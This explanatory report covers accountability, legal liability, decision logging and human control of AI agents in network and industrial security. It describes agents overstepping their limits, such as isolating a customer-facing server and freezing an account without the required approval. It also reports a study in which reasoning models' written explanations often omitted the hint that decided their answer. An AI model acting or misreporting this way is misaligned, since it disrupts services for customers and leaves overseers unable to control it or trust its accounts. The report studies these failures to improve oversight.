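In one case, an AI agent detects that something is renaming large numbers of files on an important application server. This is typical of ransomware, which renames files as it encrypts them. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends its sessions and freezes the account that its software uses. But the renaming is part of a bulk data migration that the company had approved, and isolating the server takes down a service that customers are using.

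No person decided to isolate the server, but several organisations could have made the mistake less likely. Kang and colleagues record each organisation's role, authority, duty and evidence. The table summarises these records, and its last column gives the weakness they find in the migration case.

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence | Weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that uses the agent, including its security supervisor | Take back control, halt the agent or suspend its powers | Define where the agent may act alone, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides and rollback | Versions of the agent's limits, approval logs, records of drills | The agent had no information about the migration |
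| AI security vendor | Send safety updates, warn of drift, retire response procedures | Test the agent under its stated conditions, disclose known limits, deliver updates on time | Model versions, test reports, update records | Too little testing for drift in the incoming data |
| Managed security provider, an outside firm that monitors the network | Hold back actions that await approval, report the incident | Monitor as agreed, preserve records, help investigators | Escalation logs, reports on its performance | None named |

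They also mention the infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company, which has to deliver logs good enough to serve as evidence.

The table is useful because it links duties to powers. A vendor that can't see a customer's maintenance calendar can't fairly be blamed for ignoring it, but the customer could have connected the calendar to the agent. This is the active-responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. Assigning the task to a named person before the agent goes live would close it.

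Kang and colleagues then express the company's share of accountability as a score:

L = α × E + β × (1 − P) + γ × H

E is 1 if the agent acted outside its operating envelope (the declared set of assets, times and actions within which it may act alone) and 0 otherwise. P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time. H is 1 if the company failed at least one of seven conditions of due care, such as independent testing and rehearsed overrides, and 0 otherwise. Policymakers would choose the weights α, β and γ. The score has no legal force, and its designers call it "a measurement model, not a damages function". They call the seven conditions a "safe harbor" but do not present them as legal immunity.

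They give no values for the weights. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, and a supervisor could have stopped the action in time with a probability of 0.9. In their reading of the case, the action lay outside the envelope and the company met the other conditions, so

L = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.53

Nearly all of the score comes from the missing migration schedule. If the same thing happened at night, when the chance of a timely override was only 0.2, the score would rise to 0.74.

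The result depends heavily on how one classifies the facts. The company's envelope did not mention the migration, so Kang and colleagues count the isolation as outside it. The company's lawyer could argue that failing to mention migrations does not exclude them. E would then be 0 and the score would fall to 0.03, rewarding the company for vague drafting.

A critic could instead argue for a higher score. The hypothetical agent belongs to a class that may take only reversible actions, but freezing a service account on a critical system is the paper's own example of a high-impact action. Two people must approve such actions when they affect services that customers use, and nobody approved this one. If that counts as failing a condition of due care, H becomes 1 and the score rises to 0.73. The same incident can therefore score 0.03, 0.53 or 0.73 with the same weights.

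The term for human intervention also creates the problem Elish describes. When P is high, the company's score falls because the supervisor on duty could have stopped the agent, which makes the supervisor's failure to act look worse. The score also leaves out the size of the harm, so a two-minute interruption counts the same as a two-day one, and it has no terms for the vendor or the other firms. It could help an investigator structure the questions, but a court could not use it to divide the costs.

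The paper's remedies are more practical. When the agent has no current information about planned work, it should only advise. It should need two independent signs of ransomware before isolating a server, and the company should suspend its power to act alone after repeated false alarms on the same kind of system.

### Different duties for shutdown and security under EU law

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for companies that supply or use AI. For protective systems, the strictest duties apply to AI classed as "high-risk". The Act defines AI more narrowly than the American definition that CISA and its partners cite. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. An emergency shutdown system that has learned when to trip is therefore AI under EU law, but one that uses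 only conventional trip logic is not.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. They include AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 describes these components as directly protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, and gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example. It excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes".

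Suppose a waterworks installs two machine-learning models. One stops a pump when it detects dangerous pressure, and the other blocks suspicious traffic to the pump's controller. The shutdown model is high-risk and the intrusion blocker probably isn't, but a mistake by either could cut off the water.

This distinction is less firm than it looks. A recital guides how courts read a law but can't override its articles. Article 3, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property, and a blocker that can disconnect a pump controller might meet that definition. The word "solely" also matters, because a product that looks for both attacks and equipment faults has a second purpose. The supplier states the intended purpose in its instructions and advertising, which gives it some influence over how its product is classified.

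The Annex III entry does not list chemical plants or refineries. A learned shutdown function at one of these sites can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law. Pressure equipment is a likely case, because the EU's rules for it cover limiting devices that shut equipment down.

| System | Status under the AI Act | Main duties apply from |
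|---|---|---|
| Fixed trip logic | Not AI | Other safety law already applies |
| Learned shutdown function in a waterworks or power supply | High-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
| Learned safety device for pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | High-risk product | 2 August 2028 |
| Learned intrusion blocker used only for cybersecurity | Probably not high-risk | Cyber Resilience Act: 11 December 2027 |

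The EU set the two dates for high-risk AI in amendments adopted in 2026, replacing the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Plants often keep safety equipment for decades, so a model installed in 2027 could remain exempt for a long time.

Once the Act's duties apply, suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. If companies took this seriously, it would help protect supervisors from unfair blame, because a supervisor's lack of power to intervene would be evidence against the employer. The Act also expects overseers to be able to stop the AI in a safe state. In a plant, this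 has to mean that stopping the model does not reopen a valve it has just closed.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements and lists intrusion prevention systems among those that need stricter assessment. It deals mostly with whether the product itself is secure, but it also requires products to minimise their negative effect on services that other devices provide, which might cover needless isolation.

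### Who can claim compensation in the EU

A company that breaks the AI Act risks a fine, but the Act does not compensate people who are harmed. Compensation is the purpose of the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault.

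For compensation, this avoids most of Matthias's problem, because the manufacturer can be liable without having known what its model would do. A small gap remains because, unless national law removes the defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

Other parts of the directive suit security software well. A manufacturer stays liable for a defect that its later update introduces. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, or reduce it just because someone else, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage.

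However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used professionally. If an intrusion blocker disconnected a medical device and injured a patient, the patient could claim. The company in the migration case could not recover its lost sales, and its customers could not claim merely for being unable to use its service.

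A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those other losses by making fault-based claims easier to prove. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims outside the product rules therefore depend on contracts and on each country's own law.

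### Contract limits and Delta's suit in the United States

In the United States, a business customer's contract often largely determines who bears the loss. A software contract typically caps the vendor's liability, for example at one year's fees, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. If a customer pays $1 million a year and a faulty update costs it $50 million, the customer would bear at least $49 million under such a cap. The security specialist Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management, a trade magazine, that most security vendors' contracts contain such limits, so a customer may win in court but recover less than its legal costs.

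Delta Air Lines is testing those limits after a faulty update, not an AI decision, caused the CrowdStrike outage. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights. It puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, according to Gizmodo, for a net loss of $500 million. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, which is under 2% of Delta's net loss.

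Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the suit proceed, including the claim of gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). That claim matters because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. State law defines gross negligence as a lack of even slight care, so Delta would have to show more than an ordinary programming mistake.

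Delta argues that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent because it skipped basic precautions. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's complaint that CrowdStrike released the update "without minimal testing" and did not roll it out in stages. The judge noted Delta's claim that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike can answer that it had a program to check new rules and that earlier rules of the same type had worked. A jury might find that check inadequate but still decide that it amounted to slight care.

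The two companies also disagree about who authorised the update. Delta says CrowdStrike installed it without the airline's knowledge or consent, and has sued for computer trespass. CrowdStrike says its subscription agreement gave it permission to access and update Delta's systems, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation. The court found Delta's allegations sufficient for the claim to continue. The same dispute could arise over containment software, because a customer's only consent to a particular isolation may be a contract signed years earlier.

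CrowdStrike also blames Delta for the size of the loss. It has filed its own suit, arguing that old computer systems slowed the airline's recovery, while other airlines recovered much faster. This argument could reduce what CrowdStrike owes even if it was grossly negligent, since a vendor may be responsible for the crash but not for every day of the delay. The US government also examined Delta's conduct and has since ended its inquiry, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

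By the spring of 2026, no court had decided who was at fault for the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period to 30 April describes the exchange of evidence with Delta as ongoing. The company considers further losses from legal claims over the outage reasonably possible but can't estimate them.

Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed their claims in June 2025 because a law that deregulated the airlines blocks state-law claims related to airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025). An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Neither court ruled on whether the company had been careless.

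Much of the compensation so far has come through private arrangements. CrowdStrike has made small settlement offers to some customers, and its insurers cover the full amount. United Airlines has sought payment from its own cyber insurer, which says third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Payments like these can cover a loss without anyone having to explain publicly what went wrong.

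If a learned model wrongly isolated a customer's server, the customer would probably have a weaker case than Delta. If Delta is right, CrowdStrike could have found its error by running the file on one computer. A model can pass thousands of tests and still mistake one company's migration for an attack, so the vendor could more easily show that it had taken some care. The contract's limit on liability would then probably hold, leaving the customer to bear most of the loss.

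## Can anyone reconstruct why the system acted?

A customer who wants compensation because security software wrongly disconnected a machine first has to establish what the software did. Suppose the software cuts a hospital's laboratory server off from the network. The staff may ask what happened, why the software chose this server, and how it works in general. They can find what happened in an event log, which might record that the software isolated the server at 03:12. To explain the choice, an investigator needs the evidence the software had at that moment and some way to tell which parts of it led to the decision. Explaining how the software works in general requires knowledge of its design, training data and testing, which the vendor knows best.

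CISA and its partners use separate terms for the last two questions. Explainability means making the reasoning behind an individual decision understandable, while transparency means being open about how the whole system was developed and how it operates. A product can have one without the other. Even if a vendor published a neural network's code, weights and training data, nobody might be able to tell why it blocked a particular laptop. Another vendor could keep all of that secret but display a plausible reason beside every block.

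The agencies advise operators to explore explanation tools where possible, but say that whether current tools are adequate for OT is an "open question". They warn that errors are harder to diagnose and recovery is slower when nobody can explain the model. A poor explanation could do more harm than none, because an operator who believes it might restart a pump that should stay off.

### Replaying a decision

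An investigator can check an account of a decision by replaying the decision, giving the same system the same inputs to see whether it acts the same way. Replay is easiest with fixed logic. For the pipe that trips at 48 bar, the investigator needs the three pressure readings, their times and the limit in force that day. If two readings had reached 48 bar, the system had to trip. Because someone wrote the rule, the replay also explains the decision.

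The recorded times have to be accurate. Investigators can tell which of two events came first only if the gap between their recorded times is larger than the two clocks' possible errors added together. If each clock may be off by half a second, they can't tell the order of two trips recorded 0.8 seconds apart, so they can't tell which might have caused the other.

Reconstructing a trained model's decision requires more records, including its exact inputs, the version that ran and the threshold. Suppose a model blocked a connection because it scored 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90, and the vendor retrained the model a week later. The new version might score the same connection at 0.88, and anyone who tested only that version would wrongly conclude that the original block was a malfunction. A detector that updates itself while it runs, like the one in *CANDI*, would have to save a copy of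 itself at every update. Reproducing a decision may also require the alerts already stored in the system, since stored alerts may have affected Defender's behaviour in Prinos and Brush's trials.

An AI agent's actions are even harder to reconstruct. As CISA and its partners note, engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The investigator needs the prompt, the model version and settings, every query the agent ran and every reply it received. Even then, the agent may act differently when rerun, and if the vendor has retired the model, nobody can run it.

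An agent can also write down its reasons for acting, but even a fluent explanation can omit the input that decided the outcome. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are nearly two years old and the questions had nothing to do with network defence, so today's security agents may do better or worse.

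Investigators can test an agent's stated reason by rerunning the case without it. Suppose an agent writes that it isolated a server because of a login from abroad. Investigators could run the recorded case 50 times with the login and 50 times without it. If the agent isolates the server 47 times with the login and 46 times without it, the login made little difference.

### What a log needs

Suppose a machine-learning intrusion blocker at a waterworks cuts the connection between a contractor's laptop and a pump controller at 02:14. The contractor says the work was planned. The table lists what an outsider would need to replay the decision. It combines the records that CISA and its partners recommend with a longer list from Kang and colleagues, and adds clock accuracy and earlier alerts. The last column shows which records are usually missing. Kang and colleagues give no figures on this, so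 the column is a judgement based on what ordinary network logs contain.

| Record | Entry in this case | What it lets an outsider check | In an ordinary log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and clock accuracy | 02:14:07.120, within 5 ms | The order of events on different machines | Time yes, accuracy rarely |
| Connection | Both addresses and the port | Which traffic the software blocked | Yes |
| Model inputs | 40 numbers, such as packets per second | Whether the model gives the same score again | Rarely |
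| Earlier alerts | Two from the same laptop that evening | Whether old alerts tipped the decision | Sometimes |
| Versions of the model and its settings | Model 7.3, policy 12 | Whether the replay uses the right software | Rarely |
| Score and threshold | 0.93 and 0.90 | How close the decision was | Score sometimes, threshold rarely |
| Context | No work booked, calendar last updated at 18:00 | Whether the system could have known about the work | Rarely |
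| Other actions considered | Alert only, or isolate the laptop | Whether a milder response was available | Rarely |
| Command and result | Block for one hour, successful | What the software did | Yes |
| Identity | The blocker's own account | Whether software or a person acted | Sometimes |
| Human intervention | Technician lifted the block at 02:41 | How long the effect lasted | Sometimes |

People can mistake an automatic defence for an intruder, as the analysts in Enriquez's incident did. CISA and its partners therefore want the AI's identity in the logs to differ from those of ordinary users and machines.

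With these records, the outsider can load model 7.3, enter the 40 numbers and confirm the score of 0.93. This shows that the software worked as built, but it doesn't explain the score. To learn which inputs mattered, the outsider can change them one at a time. If a normal packet rate lowers the score to 0.71, while moving the connection to two in the afternoon lowers it only to 0.92, the packet rate mattered far more than the hour. This method can mislead when inputs normally change together, because the altered case may never occur in practice.

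Storage space is a weak reason to leave the model's inputs out of the log. Forty numbers of four bytes each take 160 bytes per event. At 10 million events a day, that is 1.6 gigabytes daily, or less than 300 gigabytes over six months, which fits on one ordinary drive. Full recordings of the traffic would take far more space and might expose private data.

Kang and colleagues propose measuring a log by its evidence completeness, the fraction of required records that are available after an incident. Their default pass mark is 0.95. A log missing one of the 11 records in the table scores 0.91 and fails. But if a company requires 20 records, a log missing only the model's inputs scores 0.95 and passes, even though nobody could replay the decision without them. Some records should therefore be essential to passing, whatever the log's score.

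### A score for explanations

Some researchers want the software to judge its own explanations before it acts. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a defence with two learned policies. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. An Explainability-Transparency Score then helps to determine whether the software may proceed:

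score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Clarity is high when a few inputs account for the decision and small changes to the data don't alter the ranking of actions. Completeness is high when the software has encountered many similar situations and its explanation draws on varied inputs. Confidence is high when one action stands out and the two policies agree. If the weights are equal and the parts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the score is 0.7. The software may act alone when the score is high, collects more evidence when it is in the middle, and hands the decision to a person when it is low.

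An explanation scores higher on clarity if it rests on few inputs and higher on completeness if it uses many, so two very different explanations can get the same overall score. The paper also gives two versions of the confidence formula. When the measured disagreement between the policies is 1, the equation gives a confidence of 0.37 and the step-by-step procedure gives 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on CICIoT2023, a laboratory dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, and averaged the results of three training runs. The defence wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. These figures measure detection, not the score. They report that high scores went with strong evidence and agreement between the policies, but they publish no weights, threshold or table of scores. Some of this relationship is also built in, because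 the score is calculated partly from agreement.

No people took part in the test, so it can't show whether an analyst would understand the explanations or make better decisions with them. It also can't show that the explanations are true. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a proxy for the reliability of the system's decisions and propose that later studies measure how quickly people decide and how often they override the software.

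Another weakness is that, in the published procedure, the software simulates or executes an action before it computes its confidence score, and it writes a detailed explanation only when the score is low or the policies disagree strongly. If it isolated the wrong server with high confidence and no strong disagreement between policies, investigators would have a log of its steps but no detailed explanation.

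### Logs that an attacker can alter

An intruder who controls a computer may be able to delete or rewrite its logs. Kang and colleagues therefore want a record that the defending agent itself cannot rewrite, with a hash chain to reveal changes. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. Each new record includes the previous fingerprint:

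fingerprint of record n = hash(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

If someone changes record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 501. An attacker with full control could recompute every later fingerprint, so the company has to keep copies somewhere the attacker can't reach. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel, such as hardware that lets data out to the evidence store but nothing back in.

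A hash chain protects a record only after the software has written it. If an attacker feeds the software false data, the chain will preserve the false data. Zhang and colleagues include such an attacker in their design, who can drop, delay or replay some of the reports sent to the defence. They assume that at least one trustworthy source of data survives and that the attacker never takes over the defence software. Investigators can't assume either, so they need records from separate machines to compare.

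### Evidence that other companies hold

The waterworks may own the pump and the log but not the model. The model's vendor may refuse to release it or its training data because competitors could copy them and attackers could study them. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate access to information before they buy. Contracts should require details of the AI features and of where the models run, and should require vendors to tell customers about any signs that the AI can take inappropriate actions. The customer also has secrets, since its operating data can reveal how the plant works. As a compromise, the vendor could keep every old model version and let an independent examiner rerun disputed decisions in confidence.

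The investigation of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows how hard it can be to collect evidence even when no learned model is involved. Distribution companies and power producers held much of the data. A month after the blackout, Red Eléctrica had reported that these companies were reluctant to share it and cited confidentiality rules. In a letter to the Spanish energy minister, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), ENTSO-E asked the government to help and promised to keep the data confidential. Collection took five months and about 150 formal requests, according to Lusa's *Experts emphasise lack of data, no blame attributed in blackout report* (2025).

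Confidentiality is only part of the difficulty. Klaus Kaschnitz, the panel's co-leader, told reporters that "some data simply doesn't exist", referring mainly to small units such as rooftop solar panels. Makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, filled part of this gap. According to Power Magazine, data from two of them showed that rooftop systems tripped as the grid voltage rose.

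Larger plants lacked records too. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that grid operators in Portugal and France delivered their data promptly, but that collection in Spain was harder. Owners of some plants that had tripped said they had no fault recordings, so the panel never found out why those plants disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that poorly synchronised clocks made the exact order of many events hard to determine. Clock errors matter here because the last large group of plants disconnected within about a second.

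Decisions made by fixed rules are the easiest to replay, but that helped little without recordings. A plant with a learned model and a complete log could be easier to investigate than one with a simple relay and no log.

The panel recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, so that investigators need not negotiate access after each incident. It also recommended drills in which companies practise delivering standardised data within 24 hours. A framework can overcome a refusal to share, but companies also have to install and test the recorders beforehand so that there is data to share.

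### Records and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the supplier and the user monitor the system. Article 12 sets a minimum list of records only for certain biometric systems. A supplier of a learned shutdown function might therefore comply without keeping every input needed to replay a shutdown decision.

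Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Suppliers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the system in general and is not a record of particular decisions. Six months may be too short for the logs, since the final report on the Iberian blackout took almost 11 months, and Delta and CrowdStrike were still exchanging evidence 21 months after their outage. A company that expects a dispute should save the relevant logs immediately.

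The Act also limits vendor secrecy. National authorities can demand documentation and logs, and can obtain source code if other checks prove insufficient. The Act does not give customers access to the code. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but it exempts AI used in critical infrastructure.

After a serious incident, the supplier must notify the national authority once it has established that the AI probably played a part. The latest date depends on the harm, counting from when the supplier learned of the incident:

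| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company that uses the system must tell the supplier immediately. The supplier may send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the supplier may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule helps preserve the model version for a replay. However, a pump that stops for an hour and then restarts has probably not suffered an "irreversible" disruption, so many needless shutdowns would go unreported unless they caused other serious harm.

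These duties probably wouldn't cover a model that only blocks intrusions, but its owner may still have to report an outage under NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity for essential services. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that notice. The final report must name the likely root cause, but the directive doesn't list the records an outsider would need to check it.

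## What control can people keep when they cannot approve each action?

A good log lets people examine an automatic action only after it has happened, and the fastest actions happen too quickly for anyone to approve them first. The relay in New Mexico cleared its fault in about 25 milliseconds, before any operator could have known about the fault. People can still control such a system by deciding in advance what it may do, building in limits that apply while it acts, and preparing to reverse its mistakes.

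*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the machine may take at speed. These actions must all be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and staff review them afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the machine may not take it. The paper argues that approving every fast action would be only for show and that organisations would drop the practice.

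This rule suits network containment better than plant protection. An emergency shutdown that ruins a batch of chemicals cannot be undone, but it is still necessary because the alternative may be an explosion.

### What the nine agencies recommend

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology when no person is in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI can link actions more tightly, which raises the risk of cascading failure. They doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and they say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

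Where a plant uses AI, the agencies want thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety standard. They also want contracts to let the operator, not the vendor, switch AI features on and off. People remain responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use.

None of this is binding. The guidance imposes no requirements, and its disclaimer describes all actions taken under it as voluntary.

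The agencies' advice is compatible with protection that has to work without people, such as the automatic initiation that ONR expects for fast faults, if fixed logic carries out the fast action. The advice then keeps the AI out of the trip without requiring a person to approve it. An AI could still study a month of readings and propose a new trip limit, which an engineer would check before the fixed logic used it. The agencies suggest such intervention points wherever AI updates control logic.

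The advice is harder to apply to network defence, where no fixed rule covers every attack and an intruder may do serious damage within minutes. The agencies advise limiting AI control, which still allows some, but they don't say how much is too much, so each operator has to decide that and write it down.

### Writing down what the system may do

SecODD, the method by Kang and colleagues for dividing responsibility after a mistake, also includes a way to declare an agent's powers beforehand. Its operating envelope has four parts: classes of asset (A), time windows (T), levels of data sensitivity (D) and permitted actions (P). Formally, it is a subset of all their combinations:

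envelope ⊆ A × T × D × P

The table simplifies their example for a company's security team.

| Part | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside production, test accounts | Production access roles, services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, periods when the company has frozen changes |
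| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke everyone's credentials, change policy across several customers |

An action has to satisfy all four parts. The agent may isolate a test computer on an ordinary afternoon, but not during a migration.

The envelope of permitted actions can widen in an emergency. The agent may temporarily gain permission to isolate a production machine when there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the system's own components are trustworthy. This is risky because harmless events can look like emergencies. In the migration case, mass file renaming looked just like ransomware, so such a rule could have given the agent more power when there was no attack.

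Kang and colleagues also define four control states, which set how much authority the agent has at a given time.

| State | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | A response plan waits for an analyst |
| Reversible | Act alone if staff can undo the action within a set time | Isolate one computer |
| High-impact | Take serious actions that the company authorised beforehand, with a compulsory review afterwards | Freeze the account that a critical program uses |
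| Halt | Almost nothing | Suspension after an update fails its integrity check |

They measure human oversight by the probability that a qualified person could override the action within a set time limit. A company would estimate it from records of how fast staff acknowledge alerts, tests of the override channel and on-call schedules. One simple way to combine these is to multiply:

P = chance that the channel works × chance that a qualified person is available × chance that this person understands the problem and acts in time

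With values of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8, P is about 0.71. If someone is available only 30% of the time at night, P falls to 0.24. The multiplication assumes that the three parts fail independently, which is optimistic because a network outage could break the override channel and keep the staff busy at the same time.

The result also depends on the time limit, which the company chooses. If QNET had set the limit at ten minutes, an analyst's release of its computer after eight minutes would have counted as a successful override, even though Defender had completed the isolation within half a minute. Companies should therefore calculate the probability of stopping an action separately from the probability of reversing it before it does serious harm. The probability of stopping a trip that takes 25 milliseconds is zero, however many people are on duty.

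### Limits that work without a person

When nobody can stop an action in time, built-in limits have to keep a mistake small. Engineers have several kinds of limits, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The most thoroughly developed way for people to keep control is to put a simple safety layer beneath the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual form, called the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one if the equipment approaches an unsafe state.

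The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose an AI fills a water tank whose level rises by 1.5 percentage points a minute, and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close. The level could rise another 3 points while the valve closes, so the monitor must switch at 97% or earlier to prevent an overflow at 100%. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) calculates such limits for a mobile robot that follows a path. Its safety layer kept the robot safe during deliberately introduced faults and when a learned controller was driving.

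Engineers like the layer because, in principle, they can verify it once and then retrain the AI as often as they like. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reports that a widely used way of certifying these layers violates the conditions this depends on. A plant that relies on such a layer should therefore check whether its safety argument still holds after the AI changes.

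Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, proposes a similar layer for network defence in industrial plants. A separate program checks every action the learned policy proposes. It rejects any scan of fragile controllers and any unauthorised change to a safety system, and substitutes a harmless action, such as continued monitoring. Ghanem points out that this check blocks unsafe actions, which penalties during training can only discourage.

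Caps limit how many assets one action may affect. A cap of three accounts would have left 15 of the 18 accounts in Enriquez's lab working. Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which maintenance puts a company's clocks out of sync. One-time login codes depend on the clocks, so many logins fail at once. An agent mistakes this for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. One of the faults they find is the lack of a cap. But with a cap of three, an intruder who controlled ten accounts would keep seven of them until a person responded.

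An outage in part of Amazon's cloud on 19 and 20 October 2025 shows what can happen without a cap, although it involved fixed automation and no learned model. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, automatically remove any machine that fails a health check. New machines entered service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy equipment alternated between failing and passing the checks. The alternating results added load that slowed the checking system and triggered automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Amazon responded by adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way.

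The best evidence from AI agents in live use comes from agents that repair Microsoft's Azure cloud network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that estimates which services an action could affect and checks that enough spare equipment is available. It blocks actions above a set size and refers them to a person. Malik reports that the agents made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, that none of these visibly affected customers, and that no action went beyond its predicted limits. However, Malik works for Azure and doesn't give the number of repairs or compare these agents with agents that have no size limit. The results also may not apply to a small waterworks with only one pump, because a large cloud has spare devices to absorb mistakes.

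Rate limits guard against a long series of small actions that each stay below the cap. If an agent may isolate two computers every ten minutes and staff take half an hour to notice a fault, the fault can cut off about six computers, whereas without a limit it could cut off hundreds. At Google, a central service has applied rate limits and basic checks to automated jobs, such as upgrading machines and shutting down racks, since 2009. Schulman and Perot (2018) say in a presentation that it has "prevented many outages", but they give no count. A central service is a shared part that can fail, but it can count actions by different programs together. Without a shared count, two defences that may each isolate five machines could isolate ten between them.

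A list of protected assets keeps the system from acting against machines that many others need. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes fixed rules that can forbid action against listed addresses and require approval for medium-risk events. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that first tries each action on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only working server that translates internet names into addresses. A simulation can reveal a dependency that nobody listed, but only if the copy is up to date. Both papers describe designs and don't show how many outages such protection prevents. In Enriquez's lab, one protected emergency account would have let an administrator back in. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they also help an intruder who takes over a protected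 machine.

Making automated actions expire limits the damage even if nobody notices a mistake. Ghanem wants a catalogue that lists each action's maximum duration, the assets it affects, the approval it needs and how to undo it. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" would qualify, but "block suspicious traffic" would not. The timer should run on the device that does the blocking, because a central server may be unable to reach a machine it has cut off. An attacker might wait for the block to end, so the system should alert staff if the block expires before the threat is resolved. Ghanem did not test expiry separately from the other limits, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

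Rollback also needs preparation. The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* may take only reversible actions alone and must write a script for undoing each one. A script that an agent has just written is untested, so tested scripts for a few standard actions would be safer. Kang and colleagues would suspend an agent's power to act alone if a rollback rehearsal failed or took too long. Malik reports that automatic rollbacks on Azure followed a small percentage of repairs and all finished within their time limits. Even a successful rollback restores only the system, not the orders that a shop lost while its server was offline.

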